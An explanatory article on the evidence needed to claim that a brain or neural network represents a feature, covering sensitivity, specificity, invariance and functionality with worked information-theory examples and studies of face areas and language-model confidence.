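# Evidence that a system represents something: sensitivity, conditional specificity, invariance and functionality

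## What it means to claim that a system represents something

In neuroscience and AI research, a representation is, roughly, a pattern of activity inside a system that stands for something else, such as a face, a place or the chance that an answer is right. Neuroscientists rely heavily on the idea. On the usual account, the brain turns signals from the senses into representations of features, combines these with knowledge and goals, and turns the result into movement. Researchers have begun to explain artificial neural networks in similar terms. As The Transmitter's *What are we talking about?* notes, people use the word for different things, some meaning only a simple correlation and others something more, and neuroscientists report being quite uncertain about which findings count as evidence. Still, most of the evidence that researchers offer for such claims falls into four kinds, and two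 examples show why researchers need more than one kind.

### A face area and a confidence signal

The standard example in neuroscience is the claim that a small region on the underside of the human brain represents faces. Kanwisher, McDermott and Chun (1997), in *The fusiform face area*, scanned 15 people while they looked at pictures of faces and assorted common objects. In 12 of them, a patch of the fusiform gyrus was significantly more active for faces than for the objects.

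That is a correlation, and faces differ from common objects in many ways. They attract attention, they belong to living things and specifically to humans, and people tell them apart as individuals, which they rarely do with objects such as chairs. Activity that followed any of these differences would have produced the same scans. Kanwisher and colleagues therefore tested the same patch, in groups of five subjects, with intact faces against scrambled ones, faces against houses, and faces with the hair concealed against human hands. Hands are also human and animate, so those properties could not explain a stronger response to faces. In one test the subjects had to match consecutive pictures, which made them attend to hands as well as faces. The patch still responded more to faces, and the team rejected attention, fine-grained classification and a general response to living or human forms as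 explanations.

One remaining alternative explanation is that the face area might serve expert recognition of any kind of object, since most people have had a lifetime of practice with faces. *Interaction between perceptual and cognitive processing well acknowledged in perceptual expertise research* lists studies that link expertise with cars, birds, chess and artificial objects called greebles to greater selectivity in the face area. But the greeble results may instead reflect the objects' resemblance to faces, a possibility raised in *Is increased activation in the fusiform face area to Greebles a result of appropriate expertise training or caused by Greebles' face likeness?* Researchers still disagree about the expertise explanation.

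The second claim is that large language models, the networks behind chatbots, represent how confident they are. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) studied Gemma 3 27B, a Google model whose internals anyone can inspect. The model answered trivia questions and then rated its confidence in each answer. The researchers recorded its activations, the numbers a network computes while producing its output, at the line break just after the answer. They then fitted a probe, a simple statistical model, to predict the stated confidence from those activations. The activations accounted for 38.0% of the variance in stated confidence, while six measures based on the probabilities of the words in the answer together accounted for 10.0%.

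So the activations contain information about stated confidence that the word probabilities do not. The probe result does not establish what that information is. It could be the question's difficulty, topic, or wording.

Probes do go wrong in this way. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) asked Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, 784 factual questions. It got 47.3% right when the facts predated the end of its training data and 19.5% when they were newer. A probe for correct answers can therefore score well by detecting, in effect, that a question mentions 2025. The activations improved on the best prediction from features of the question alone by about three percentage points or less, which was within the noise. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), a baseline of four simple measures of difficulty, including prompt length, predicted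 correctness better than every activation probe in transfer tests.

By contrast, wording is a poor explanation of what the probes found in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026). The paper reports that 202 surface features of the question and answer texts predicted whether a model would later endorse its own answer barely better than chance (0.564, where 0.5 is guessing).

A second problem, which controlling for wording does not solve, is that a system can contain information that has no effect on what it does. Kumaran and colleagues could also read confidence from the token right after the line break, but changing the activations there did not affect the confidence the model then stated.

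### Four variables and an apple

Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, use a toy experiment to keep these possibilities apart. A researcher shows apples to a participant and records brain activity, and the participant decides whether to eat each apple. The hypothesis is that some brain response represents ripeness. It involves four variables:

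- The internal state (r) is the measured activity that supposedly does the representing, here the brain response.
- The feature of interest (s) is what the internal state supposedly represents, here ripeness.
- A rival feature (n) is anything else that the internal state might track, such as the apple's colour.
- The behaviour (b) is the report, choice or output that may depend on the internal state, here eating the apple or leaving it.

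Rival features can relate to an apple's ripeness in different ways. Pohl and colleagues name the apple's age, its colour and the colour of its packaging. Age causes ripeness, and colour usually correlates with it. The colour of the packaging may be unrelated to ripeness but still affect the brain of someone looking at it.

Suppose the researcher uses a variety in which red apples tend to be ripe and green ones do not, and never considers colour. A response that tracks only redness will then look like a response to ripeness. The researcher can correct this by using a variety whose apples can be ripe while still green, so that colour and ripeness vary separately. The response will then carry information about colour among apples of the same ripeness, but none about ripeness among apples of the same colour. The conclusion reverses even though the brain is the same, because the first analysis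 left out colour. All evidence of this kind is limited in the same way, because a result rules out only the alternative features that someone thought to include.

### Four kinds of evidence

| Kind of evidence | Question | In the apple experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Can a researcher infer the feature of interest from the internal state? | Does the response differ between ripe and unripe apples? |
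| Conditional specificity | Does the internal state still vary with the feature of interest while rival features stay fixed? | Among green apples only, does the response differ between ripe and unripe ones? |
| Invariance | Does the internal state stay the same when a rival feature changes and the feature of interest does not? | Among ripe apples only, is the response the same for red and green ones? |
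| Functionality | Does later processing or behaviour use the internal state as a source of information about the feature? | If a researcher alters the response, does the choice to eat alter with it? |

Conditional specificity and invariance are easy to mix up. A researcher tests conditional specificity by varying ripeness while keeping colour fixed, and invariance by varying colour while keeping ripeness fixed. A response that is strong for ripe apples, and slightly stronger when they are red, passes the test of conditional specificity but is not fully invariant to colour.

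A response that is invariant to colour can still be correlated with it, provided that ripeness accounts for the whole correlation. In an orchard where ripe apples are mostly red, even a perfect ripeness signal will be higher on average for red apples.

Functionality differs from the other three criteria because it concerns causes. A neighbouring patch of brain might pick up stray activity from the real ripeness response. Its activity would differ between ripe and unripe apples and predict what the participant eats, even though no later process uses it. Activity in an area that monitors the participant's own actions would also correlate with the choice, but only because it follows the choice. Correlations with behaviour cannot rule out such cases, so Pohl and colleagues put special weight on experiments that change the internal state directly while leaving the stimulus and the task unchanged.

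The face experiments of 1997 fit this scheme fairly well. The contrast between faces and objects showed sensitivity. The comparisons with hands addressed conditional specificity by holding humanness and animacy fixed. The area responds to faces from the front and from the side, which suggests invariance to viewing angle, though Pohl and colleagues advise caution because the inference rests on failing to find a difference. Scans of people looking at pictures could not establish functionality. Later research on the face area has addressed all four criteria.

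### Where the framework came from

The scheme began with Walker, Pohl and colleagues (2023), who asked in *Studying the neural representations of uncertainty* (*Nature Neuroscience*) how one could show that brain activity represents uncertainty. This is a harder case than apples. A hiker who looks at a steep slope has an impression of how steep it is and some doubt about that impression. Anyone can measure the steepness, but the doubt belongs to the hiker's belief, so researchers have to use a measurable proxy, such as the noise in an image or the person's own rating.

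Using a proxy for uncertainty can introduce confounds. For example, people are less certain about the tilt of a striped pattern when its contrast is low, so activity that represents their uncertainty should change with contrast, but so will activity that only tracks contrast. Walker and colleagues therefore required activity to still follow uncertainty when contrast is fixed. They used sensitivity, specificity, invariance and functionality to compare two research traditions. One searches the brain for activity that correlates with a proxy, and the other starts from a theory of how neurons encode a feature and calculates the uncertainty from their activity. The traditions had different gaps. Studies in the first had more often tested invariance, and one branch of the second was strong on functionality.

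Three years later, in *Nature Reviews Neuroscience*, Pohl and colleagues extended the scheme from uncertainty to features of the environment in general and gave it a mathematical form. They also redefined "specificity", which can confuse anyone who reads both papers. In 2023 it meant that the activity follows the feature while a competing variable stays fixed. In 2026 they called that "conditional specificity" and used "specificity" for the share of all the variation in the internal state that the feature explains.

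Both papers have modest aims. Walker and colleagues present their criteria as ones that neuroscientists already use, if not always under those names, and Pohl and colleagues say they are systematising existing practice. To support this, they review research on the orientation of lines, on number and on spatial location, and find that each field has addressed all four dimensions. These famous cases helped to shape the methods, so they fit the scheme better than an average line of research might. Stronger support comes from the dispute over whether the parietal cortex represents number or some blend of number and size, because both sides treat invariance to size as relevant.

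The dimensions are matters of degree. In the 2026 paper, the measures for sensitivity, specificity and invariance each run from 0 to 1. Pohl and colleagues set no passing score and no order of testing. They discuss how neuroscientists gather evidence for a representation and leave aside the philosophical question of what a representation is.

Pohl and colleagues restrict their main account to features of the participant's environment. This excludes goals, motor commands, imaginings and uncertainty, and for uncertainty they refer back to the 2023 paper. A language model's confidence is also not a feature of its environment, so a claim that the model represents it has to address the problems with proxies that Walker and colleagues described. For artificial networks in general, Pohl and colleagues say only that their framework is a "natural starting point".

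### What researchers can record and change

Any measurement of a brain's internal state captures only part of it. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), the method used in the face studies, measures changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue, each containing a very large number of neurons. These changes lag behind the neurons' activity by a few seconds. Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages at the scalp. It tracks activity much faster than fMRI but locates it much less precisely. Implanted electrodes can record single neurons firing, but they require surgery and reach only a tiny fraction of the cells.

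Researchers can also change brain activity, though imprecisely. In a 1990 experiment, stimulating neurons that prefer one direction of motion biased monkeys' reports towards that direction. Pohl and colleagues treat this experiment as a model test of functionality. Other groups have damaged the same brain area in monkeys with chemicals, or suppressed its human counterpart with magnetic pulses from outside the skull. Both procedures impaired motion perception.

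An artificial network is far more open to inspection. A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers called activations. A stack of layers then processes these lists. Each layer updates the list at every position, partly through attention, which draws on the lists at earlier positions. After the last layer, the network converts the list at the final position into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. The model picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

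The model that Kazei studied has a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens and 28 layers, each of which produces 2,048 numbers per position. With the input to the first layer included, a single question yields 59,392 numbers at its last position alone, before the model starts its answer.

Because the model can't attend to later text, experimenters can rule out that text's influence on activations recorded earlier. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues recorded activations at a line break before the request for a confidence rating, so whatever their probe found there had formed without the request.

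Researchers can change a network's computation with a few lines of code. They can copy activations from one run into another (patching), replace them with an average, cut the attention between two positions, or add a chosen list of numbers to the activations (steering). In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B multiple-choice questions with an option to abstain. They subtracted the average activations in 25 low-confidence trials from the average in 25 high-confidence trials, and added a scaled version of the difference while the model worked on new questions. The model abstained on 28.2% of questions without steering, 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence.

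Brains and networks also differ in noise. The same picture shown twice to the same person produces two different brain responses, because neurons fire partly at random and because arousal and attention drift. A network that always picks the most probable token ordinarily produces the same activations each time it gets the same prompt. When its activations vary, the cause is in the text, and the researcher has to find out which feature of the text is responsible.

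All of this depends on access to the system's internal state. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues ran their main behavioural analyses on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which gave them output probabilities but no activations, so they had to switch to Gemma for steering. With a closed model, outsiders can relate questions to answers and to any scores the company releases, but they cannot measure or alter the internal state.

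## The measures defined and calculated on a small example

Pohl and colleagues define sensitivity, specificity and invariance using information theory, the mathematics of communication that Claude Shannon founded in the 1940s. Its formulas depend only on probabilities, not on what the signals mean, so the same ones apply to ripe apples, firing neurons and the activations of a language model. The calculations require little more than logarithms and averages.

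### Entropy and mutual information

An outcome with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of information. Heads on a fair coin has probability 1/2 and carries 1 bit. An outcome with probability 1/4 carries 2 bits, and an outcome with probability 1 carries none. Halving the probability adds one bit, so rarer outcomes carry more information.

Entropy, written H, is the average information over all the outcomes of a variable, counting each outcome in proportion to its probability:

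H(x) = Σ p(x) log₂(1/p(x))

Entropy measures how uncertain someone is before seeing an outcome. *A Visual Introduction to Information Theory* uses the example of drawing coloured marbles from an urn. If four colours are equally likely, each draw has an entropy of 2 bits. If the probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the entropy is (1/2 × 1) + (1/4 × 2) + (1/8 × 3) + (1/8 × 3) = 1.75 bits, because the draw is easier to predict. If every marble is blue, the entropy is 0.

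For a variable with only two values, the entropy depends on how evenly they are split. Three cases cover most of the calculations below:

- A 50/50 split has an entropy of 1 bit.
- An 82/18 split has an entropy of (0.82 × 0.286) + (0.18 × 2.474) = 0.680 bits.
- A 90/10 split has an entropy of (0.9 × 0.152) + (0.1 × 3.322) = 0.469 bits.

Conditional entropy, H(x|y), is the average uncertainty about x that remains once y is known. It is the average of the entropies of x for each value of y, weighted by how often each value occurs. Suppose that half of all apples are ripe, but that 90% of the red ones are ripe and only 10% of the green ones. Before seeing an apple's colour, a shopper has 1 bit of uncertainty about its ripeness. Seeing either colour reduces this to 0.469 bits, the entropy of a 90/10 split.

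Mutual information is the difference between the two:

I(x;y) = H(x) − H(x|y)

Colour provides 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits of information about ripeness. Mutual information is symmetric, so ripeness provides the same amount of information about colour. It is 0 when the variables are independent, and it cannot exceed the smaller of their entropies. It can also detect relationships that an ordinary correlation misses. A response that is strong for unripe and rotten apples but weak for ripe ones may have no correlation with an apple's age, yet it still carries information about it. Timme and Lapish (2018), in *A Tutorial for Information Theory in Neuroscience*, give this ability to capture non-linear relationships as one reason the method suits data from the brain.

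Conditional mutual information is what y adds about x for someone who already knows a third variable, z:

I(x;y|z) = H(x|z) − H(x|y,z)

### The five formulas

In the notation of the apple experiment, s is the feature of interest, n is a rival feature and r is the internal state.

| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | I(s;r) / H(s) | Share of the uncertainty about the feature that the internal state removes |
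| Specificity | I(s;r) / H(r) | Share of the variation in the internal state that the feature explains |
| Conditional sensitivity | I(s;r\|n) / H(s\|n) | Sensitivity for someone who already knows the rival feature |
| Conditional specificity | I(s;r\|n) / H(r\|n) | Specificity for someone who already knows the rival feature |
| Invariance | 1 − I(n;r\|s) / H(r\|s) | Share of the variation left in the internal state, with the feature fixed, that the rival feature does not explain |

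The division is needed because the same number of bits can be a large or small share of the information about a feature. Half a bit is half the information needed to determine the value of a balanced two-valued feature, but only a tenth of that needed for a feature with 32 equally likely values. After the division, each measure runs from 0 to 1.

Sensitivity and specificity have the same numerator but different denominators. A researcher can infer the feature from the internal state without error if sensitivity is 1, and can infer the internal state from the feature without error if specificity is 1. Pohl and colleagues don't expect either measure to reach 1 in practice. Someone who is bad at telling trees apart may represent an oak as a beech, which lowers sensitivity. Neural noise, arousal and mind wandering lower specificity.

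Functionality has no formula of this kind. The five measures depend only on how often each combination of s, n and r occurs, and two internal states with identical frequencies can have different causal roles. A neighbouring patch of brain that carried an exact copy of the real ripeness response would get the same score on every measure. Only an intervention would distinguish the two, even if behaviour were added to the calculation.

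Statistics about behaviour are still useful as preliminary evidence. Walker and colleagues suggest versions of the other criteria that test how behaviour depends on the internal state, rather than how the internal state depends on the feature. Pohl and colleagues also mention intersection information, which measures how much information s, r and b have in common. This is stricter than checking the links from s to r and from r to b separately, since a response could carry information about ripeness but predict the choice only because it also follows hunger. However, an exact copy would also pass this test.

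### Two responses to the same apples

Now suppose a researcher shows a participant apples that are ripe or unripe and red or green. Out of every 100 apples, 45 are ripe and red, 45 are unripe and green, 5 are ripe and green, and 5 are unripe and red, so colour and ripeness agree on 90% of trials. The researcher records two brain responses, each of which is either high or low.

- Response A follows colour with 10% error. It is high for 90% of red apples and 10% of green ones, whether or not they are ripe.
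- Response B follows ripeness with 10% error. It is high for 90% of ripe apples and 10% of unripe ones, whatever their colour.

Only B is a plausible representation of ripeness, but A also carries information about it. A is high for a ripe apple if the apple is red and the response is correct (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81), or if the apple is green and the response is wrong (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01). So A is high for 82% of ripe apples and, by the same reasoning, low for 82% of unripe ones. A researcher who guesses ripeness from A will be right 82% of the time. The five scores for A follow.

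- Sensitivity: H(s) is 1. Given the response, the split between ripe and unripe is 82/18, so H(s|r) is 0.680 and I(s;r) is 0.320. The score is 0.320 / 1 = 0.32.
- Specificity: A is high on half of the trials, so H(r) is also 1 and the score is again 0.32.
- Conditional sensitivity and conditional specificity: among red apples, A is high 90% of the time whether the apple is ripe or not, and among green apples it is high 10% of the time. Ripeness makes no difference once colour is fixed, so I(s;r|n) is 0 and so are both scores.
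- Invariance to colour: H(r|s) is 0.680. For someone who knows the colour as well, only the 10% error is left, so H(r|s,n) is 0.469. Colour therefore explains 0.680 − 0.469 = 0.211 bits, and the score is 1 − 0.211 / 0.680 = 0.69.

For B, guesses about ripeness are right 90% of the time.

- Sensitivity: given the response, the split is 90/10, so H(s|r) is 0.469 and I(s;r) is 0.531. The score is 0.53.
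- Specificity: H(r) is 1, so the score is again 0.53.
- Conditional sensitivity: knowing the colour leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty about ripeness. B matches the colour on 82% of trials, so H(r|n) is 0.680, and H(r|s,n) is 0.469. This makes I(s;r|n) 0.211 bits, and the score is 0.211 / 0.469 = 0.45.
- Conditional specificity: the same 0.211 bits divided by H(r|n) gives 0.211 / 0.680 = 0.31.
- Invariance to colour: among ripe apples, B is high 90% of the time whether they are red or green. Colour explains nothing once ripeness is fixed, and the score is 1.

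The researcher then repeats the experiment with 25 apples of each type in every 100, so that colour and ripeness are independent. A is now high for half of the ripe apples and half of the unripe ones, so guessing ripeness from A is no better than chance, and A's first four scores are 0. For invariance, H(r|s) has risen to 1 while H(r|s,n) is still 0.469, so A's score is 0.469 / 1 = 0.47. B still carries 0.531 bits about ripeness. Colour no longer helps to predict either ripeness or B, so H(s), H(r), H(s|n) and H(r|n) are all 1, and B's first four scores are all 0.53.

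| | A, 90% agreement | B, 90% agreement | A, independent | B, independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct guesses about ripeness | 82% | 90% | 50% | 90% |
| Sensitivity | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Specificity | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Conditional sensitivity | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Conditional specificity | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Invariance to colour | 0.69 | 1 | 0.47 | 1 |

Sensitivity and specificity are equal here only because ripeness and the responses each have an entropy of 1 bit. Suppose that the electrodes record B together with a second signal that follows the participant's alertness. This signal is high half of the time and is unrelated to the apples. The recording now has an entropy of 2 bits but still carries 0.531 bits about ripeness, so sensitivity stays at 0.53 while specificity halves to 0.27. Low specificity is therefore normal for recordings that contain many signals,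 such as a whole layer of a language model. In a supplement to their paper, Pohl and colleagues suggest measuring specificity on only the relevant aspect of the internal state. In this example, that means dropping the alertness signal, which brings specificity back to 0.53.

### How confounds and noise change the scores

When colour and ripeness mostly agree, A looks better at detecting ripeness than it is. A researcher who had only the ripeness labels would see 82% correct guesses and a sensitivity of 0.32, both due entirely to colour. A less noisy response to colour would raise both figures. With no error, A would always match the colour, which agrees with ripeness on 90% of trials. It would then have the same accuracy, sensitivity and specificity as B, and only the conditional measures and invariance would differ.

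The invariance score has a weakness of its own, which is that noise can raise it. A depends on colour and nothing else, yet its invariance to colour is 0.69 in one design and 0.47 in the other. The score is the share of the leftover variation that colour does not explain, and random error counts towards that share. Making A noisier makes it look more invariant:

| Error rate of A | Invariance to colour, 90% agreement | Invariance to colour, independent |
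|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| 30% | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 |

At 30% error, H(r|s,n) is the entropy of a 70/30 split, 0.881 bits. H(r|s) is 0.925 bits in the first design, where A is high for 66% of ripe apples, and 1 bit in the second, so the invariance scores are 0.95 and 0.88. At 50% error, A is random and unrelated to the apples, yet its invariance is perfect. A high invariance score is therefore little evidence that A represents a feature unless A is also sensitive to that feature, preferably with the rival feature held fixed.

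One way to remove noise from specificity is to change the denominator. Pohl and colleagues describe a 2017 study of rat visual cortex that divided I(s;r) by the total information the response carried about the stimulus, instead of by H(r). With this denominator, B scores 1 in both designs. A scores 0.320 / 0.531 = 0.60 when colour and ripeness mostly agree and 0 when they are independent, so the confound still affects the measure.

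Having no noise also causes problems. If B never made an error, H(r|s) would be 0 and the formula for invariance would contain 0/0. Pohl and colleagues give a score of 1 in one such case, which is a sensible convention rather than a result. A language model that always produces the same activations for the same prompt can instead get a score of 0. If n stands for everything else about the prompt, then s and n together determine the activations, so H(r|s,n) is 0, and invariance is 0 whenever the activations vary at all between prompts with the same s. A claim of invariance therefore has to name particular rival features, such as the prompt's length or language.

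### Why the scores depend on the choice of stimuli

B's conditional sensitivity was 0.45 in the first design and 0.53 in the second because the apples were sampled differently, not because B changed. In the first design, 90% of red apples were ripe, so knowing that an apple was red left less uncertainty about whether it was ripe.

The same effect occurs on noisy communication lines. Roweis (2005) shows in *Lecture 13* that for a two-valued signal with a fixed error rate, the mutual information is the entropy of the output minus the entropy of the error, and that the entropy of the output depends on the mix of inputs. For B, the entropy of the error is 0.469 bits. If half of the apples are ripe, the entropy of the output is 1 bit, so the mutual information is 0.531 bits. If 90% of the apples are ripe, B is high on 82% of trials, the entropy of the output is 0.680 bits, and the mutual information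 is only 0.211 bits. Sensitivity is then 0.45 and specificity 0.31, the same as the conditional scores in the first design and for the same reason.

The unbalanced sample also shows that a response can carry information without improving accuracy. B removes 45% of the uncertainty about ripeness, but guessing from B is right 90% of the time, the same as calling every apple ripe. When B is low, the apple is equally likely to be ripe or unripe, so B never gives a researcher a reason to call an apple unripe. Someone who looked only at accuracy among the red apples of the first design could wrongly conclude that B adds no information beyond colour.

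Measures from real recordings also depend on the stimuli. In *Efficient population coding of naturalistic whisker motion in the ventro-posterior medial thalamus*, each spike carried more information when the whiskers moved as they would over a natural texture than when their motion was white noise. Pohl and colleagues cite a comparable result, in which natural sounds gave higher estimates of specificity. According to *Neuronal coding of multiscale temporal features in communication sequences*, a study of the bat auditory cortex, the probabilities in the formulas depend on how researchers define the set of stimuli and how they quantify the response. A sensitivity of 0.5 in one experiment and 0.3 in another may therefore reflect different stimuli rather than different neurons.

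Artificial samples are sometimes more useful than natural ones. In nature, more items usually take up more space, so researchers who study number build sets of dots in which number, size and spacing vary as independently as possible. This makes it easier to tell which feature a response follows, but the scores may not apply to everyday scenes.

The conditional scores can also be higher than the unconditional ones. Suppose that colour and ripeness are independent and that a response is high only for ripe green apples and unripe red ones. The response alone gives no information about ripeness, so sensitivity is 0. Among red apples, however, a high response always means unripe and a low one always means ripe, so conditional sensitivity is 1. Invariance to colour is 0. In Pohl and colleagues' analysis, a response like this represents the combination of ripeness and colour, not either one alone.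 They take a conditional score above the unconditional one as a sign that the researcher should look for a combination.

All of these calculations assume variables with discrete values, like ripe and unripe. Voltages and activations vary continuously, and the entropy of a continuous variable depends on its units. Recording a voltage in millivolts instead of volts adds log₂(1000), or about 10 bits, to its entropy but doesn't change its mutual information with other variables. The ratio of mutual information to entropy therefore changes with the scale, as *NMINE* (2026) notes. Researchers often sort the values into bins to avoid this, but the results depend on the bins. *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) warns that in networks without noise, estimates from binned activations can reflect how tightly the activations cluster rather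 than how much information the network has lost.

### Other meanings of the same words

The 2023 and 2026 papers define "specificity" differently, and this affects the verdict on A. By the standard of Walker and colleagues, now called conditional specificity, A is not specific to ripeness at all, even in the first design. By the 2026 definition, its specificity in that design is 0.32.

In medical testing and machine learning, "sensitivity" and "specificity" have different meanings. Sensitivity is the true positive rate, the share of real cases that a test detects, and specificity is the true negative rate, the share of healthy people it correctly clears. If a high value of B counts as a positive test for ripeness, both rates are 0.90, whereas B's information-theoretic sensitivity and specificity are both 0.53 with balanced apples. If 90% of the apples are ripe, the medical rates stay at 0.90,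 but the information-theoretic sensitivity and specificity drop to 0.45 and 0.31. A response that is always high would have a true positive rate of 1 but carry no information about ripeness. Pohl and colleagues see a loose analogy, because a good test and a good representation both respond to their target and not to other things, but the quantities are different.

These measures have other names. Statisticians call the formula for sensitivity the uncertainty coefficient, and early work on spike trains called specificity "coding efficiency". *ConceptTracer* (2026), which describes a tool for examining neurons in artificial networks, scores the link between a neuron and a concept with a normalised form of mutual information, which it calls "saliency".

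Definitions of invariance differ. *When sufficiency is insufficient* (2025) describes an invariant representation as one that filters out nuisance variables, so that information about them is close to zero, without first holding the feature of interest constant. When the features are correlated, this is much stricter than Pohl and colleagues' definition. In the first design, B matches the colour of the apple on 82% of trials and carries 0.32 bits of information about it, only because ripe apples are mostly red. B would fail the stricter test, although its invariance to colour is a perfect 1 on Pohl and colleagues' definition.

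## Stating the claim: the feature, its proxy and its rivals

Before any test, a researcher has to choose the feature of interest, the internal state and the rival features, and say what result would count against the claim. These choices determine what s, n and r stand for in the measures, and different choices can reverse the result, as leaving out colour did in the apple experiment.

The claim "this area represents faces" does not fully specify the feature. The feature could have two values, face and no face, or a different value for each person. The 1997 scans compared faces with other things, so they provide evidence about whether a face is present, not whose face it is. Pohl and colleagues prefer the term "feature" to "category" because many features are never absent; a line, for example, always has some orientation.

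It also helps to decide in advance which failures matter. Suppose a response follows ripeness while participants choose what to eat, but not while they count the apples. This could be evidence that the response doesn't represent ripeness, but Pohl and colleagues point out that the brain may represent a feature only when it has to. The result counts against a claim that the response represents ripeness whenever an apple is in view, but not against a claim limited to choices about eating.

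### Starting from a feature or from a site

The face study started from a feature and looked for the part of the brain that represents it. Other studies start from a site. For example, a researcher might record from one neuron in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to process signals from the eyes, and vary the image to find out what makes it fire. AI researchers use both approaches. They fit probes for a chosen concept at every layer of a network, or pick one artificial neuron and collect the texts that activate it.

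Researchers who check many sites for one feature may find a match by chance. If they instead check many features at one site, a feature that nobody tried might fit better than the best one they found. For instance, V1 neurons respond to the orientation of lines, but Walker and colleagues note that these neurons may really represent how strongly certain small elements are present in the image. Researchers can also combine the two strategies, refining their description of the site and their list of features together.

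### Why uncertainty needs a proxy

Uncertainty, like the hiker's doubt about the slope, belongs to the observer, so nobody can measure it directly. Walker and colleagues define it by the possibilities that remain open, given the sensory input and the observer's assumptions about how the world produces it. Because uncertainty depends on those assumptions, which may be wrong or oversimplified, the input alone does not determine it.

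The definition still leaves a choice of measure. Suppose an observer thinks a coin lies at one of two equally likely spots. The entropy is 1 bit whether the spots are 2 cm or 20 cm apart, but the standard deviation, which measures spread, is 1 cm in the first case and 10 cm in the second. Brain activity that follows one measure need not follow the other. Walker and colleagues also leave open whether the brain keeps track of all the possibilities and their probabilities without summarising them in a single number.

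Researchers take their proxies for uncertainty from either the input or the behaviour.

The simplest input proxies are properties that make a judgement harder, such as noise or low contrast in an image. Orientation is another, since people are less certain about slanted lines than about vertical or horizontal ones. A more elaborate proxy comes from an ideal-observer model, which calculates how uncertain a perfect reasoner would be given the same input and the true rules of the task.

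A coin-catching task shows how much these proxies can differ. In the version that *Reduced Context Updating but Intact Visual Priors in Autism* describes, participants see a pond and five blue dots, which stand for the splashes of a hidden coin. They move a net to where they think the coin fell. They also know which of two throwers threw it, and that one of the throwers hits the middle of the pond more reliably. If splashes scatter around the coin with standard deviation d, coins scatter around the middle with standard deviation p, and both follow bell curves, then an ideal observer's uncertainty u is given by

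1/u² = 5/d² + 1/p²

Suppose d is 10 cm. With an accurate thrower (p = 3 cm), the uncertainty u is 2.5 cm. With a wild thrower (p = 10 cm) and the same dots, u is 4.1 cm. A researcher who used the spread of the dots as the proxy would treat the two cases as equal. Walker and colleagues therefore recommend varying people's prior expectations, which partly separates their uncertainty from what is on the screen.

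Neither the spread of the dots nor the ideal-observer model captures uncertainty that arises inside the observer, from noisy neurons or faulty reasoning. Behaviour reflects this uncertainty, but other influences intervene between the two.

| Proxy | Source | What it misses or mixes in |
|---|---|---|
| Noise or contrast | Input | Misses prior expectations and internal noise |
| Ideal-observer model | Input | Misses internal noise and the observer's mistaken assumptions |
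| Confidence rating | Behaviour | Misses what people cannot introspect; mixes in how they use the scale |
| Time spent waiting for a reward | Behaviour | Mixes in patience and how much the reward matters |
| Opting out of a bet | Behaviour | Mixes in attitudes to risk |
| Scatter of repeated answers | Behaviour | Misses differences between single trials; mixes in clumsy movements |

Walker and colleagues find evidence more convincing when researchers use an input proxy to identify the brain activity and then check whether that activity also predicts behaviour. They do not rank input proxies above behavioural ones or the reverse.

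### Searching the brain or starting from a code

Walker and colleagues compared two research traditions, which they call the correlational and code-driven approaches. Correlational researchers look for brain activity that varies with a proxy for the observer's uncertainty, and assume nothing about how the brain encodes the feature that the observer is uncertain about. Code-driven researchers assume a particular code for that feature, calculate the uncertainty from it, and use a proxy only to check the result.

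Vilares and colleagues (2012) took the correlational approach in the study that introduced the coin-catching task. Participants in an fMRI scanner estimated the centre of a cloud of dots that was either tightly clustered or widely spread. The researchers had no firm expectation about where the brain would represent the resulting uncertainty, so they tested every voxel, the small block of tissue that makes up one unit of an fMRI image. Activity in the early visual cortex rose with the spread of the dots.

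This doesn't show that the early visual cortex represents uncertainty. A wide cloud also covers more of the visual field than a narrow one, and this part of the brain is laid out as a map of the visual field, so its activity might reflect only the size of the cloud.

Searching many places also makes chance matches more likely. If a test has a 5% false-positive rate and a researcher applies it to 20 independent regions that have nothing to do with uncertainty, the chance of at least one match is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Lowering the rate to 0.25% per region brings the overall chance back to about 5%. Such corrections are routine, but they work only if the researcher counts every attempt, including those that used other proxies or processed the data differently. The same applies when a researcher fits a probe at each of a network's 28 layers and reports the best one.

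Geurts and colleagues (2022) took the code-driven approach. In their study, 32 people looked at low-contrast striped patterns, turned a bar to match the orientation of each one, and rated their confidence. The analysis had three steps:

1. The researchers fitted a model of how the visual cortex responds to orientation. It gave each voxel an average response to every orientation, plus random variation around that average.
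2. They ran the model in reverse. For the activity on a given trial, it gave the probability of each orientation that could have produced it.
3. They took the standard deviation of those probabilities as the uncertainty on that trial and compared it with the person's rating.

Made-up numbers can illustrate the second step. Suppose the stripes are equally likely beforehand to be at 25°, 35°, 45°, 55° or 65°, and no other orientation is possible. One pattern of activity has a probability of 0.06 if the stripes are at 45°, 0.02 if they are at 35° or 55°, and 0 otherwise. Dividing the probability at each orientation by the sum across all five gives 0.6 for 45° and 0.2 each for 35° and 55°, with a standard deviation of 6°. Another pattern has a probability of 0.02 at all five orientations. Its average is also 45°, but its standard deviation is 14°, so it leaves more uncertainty about the orientation.

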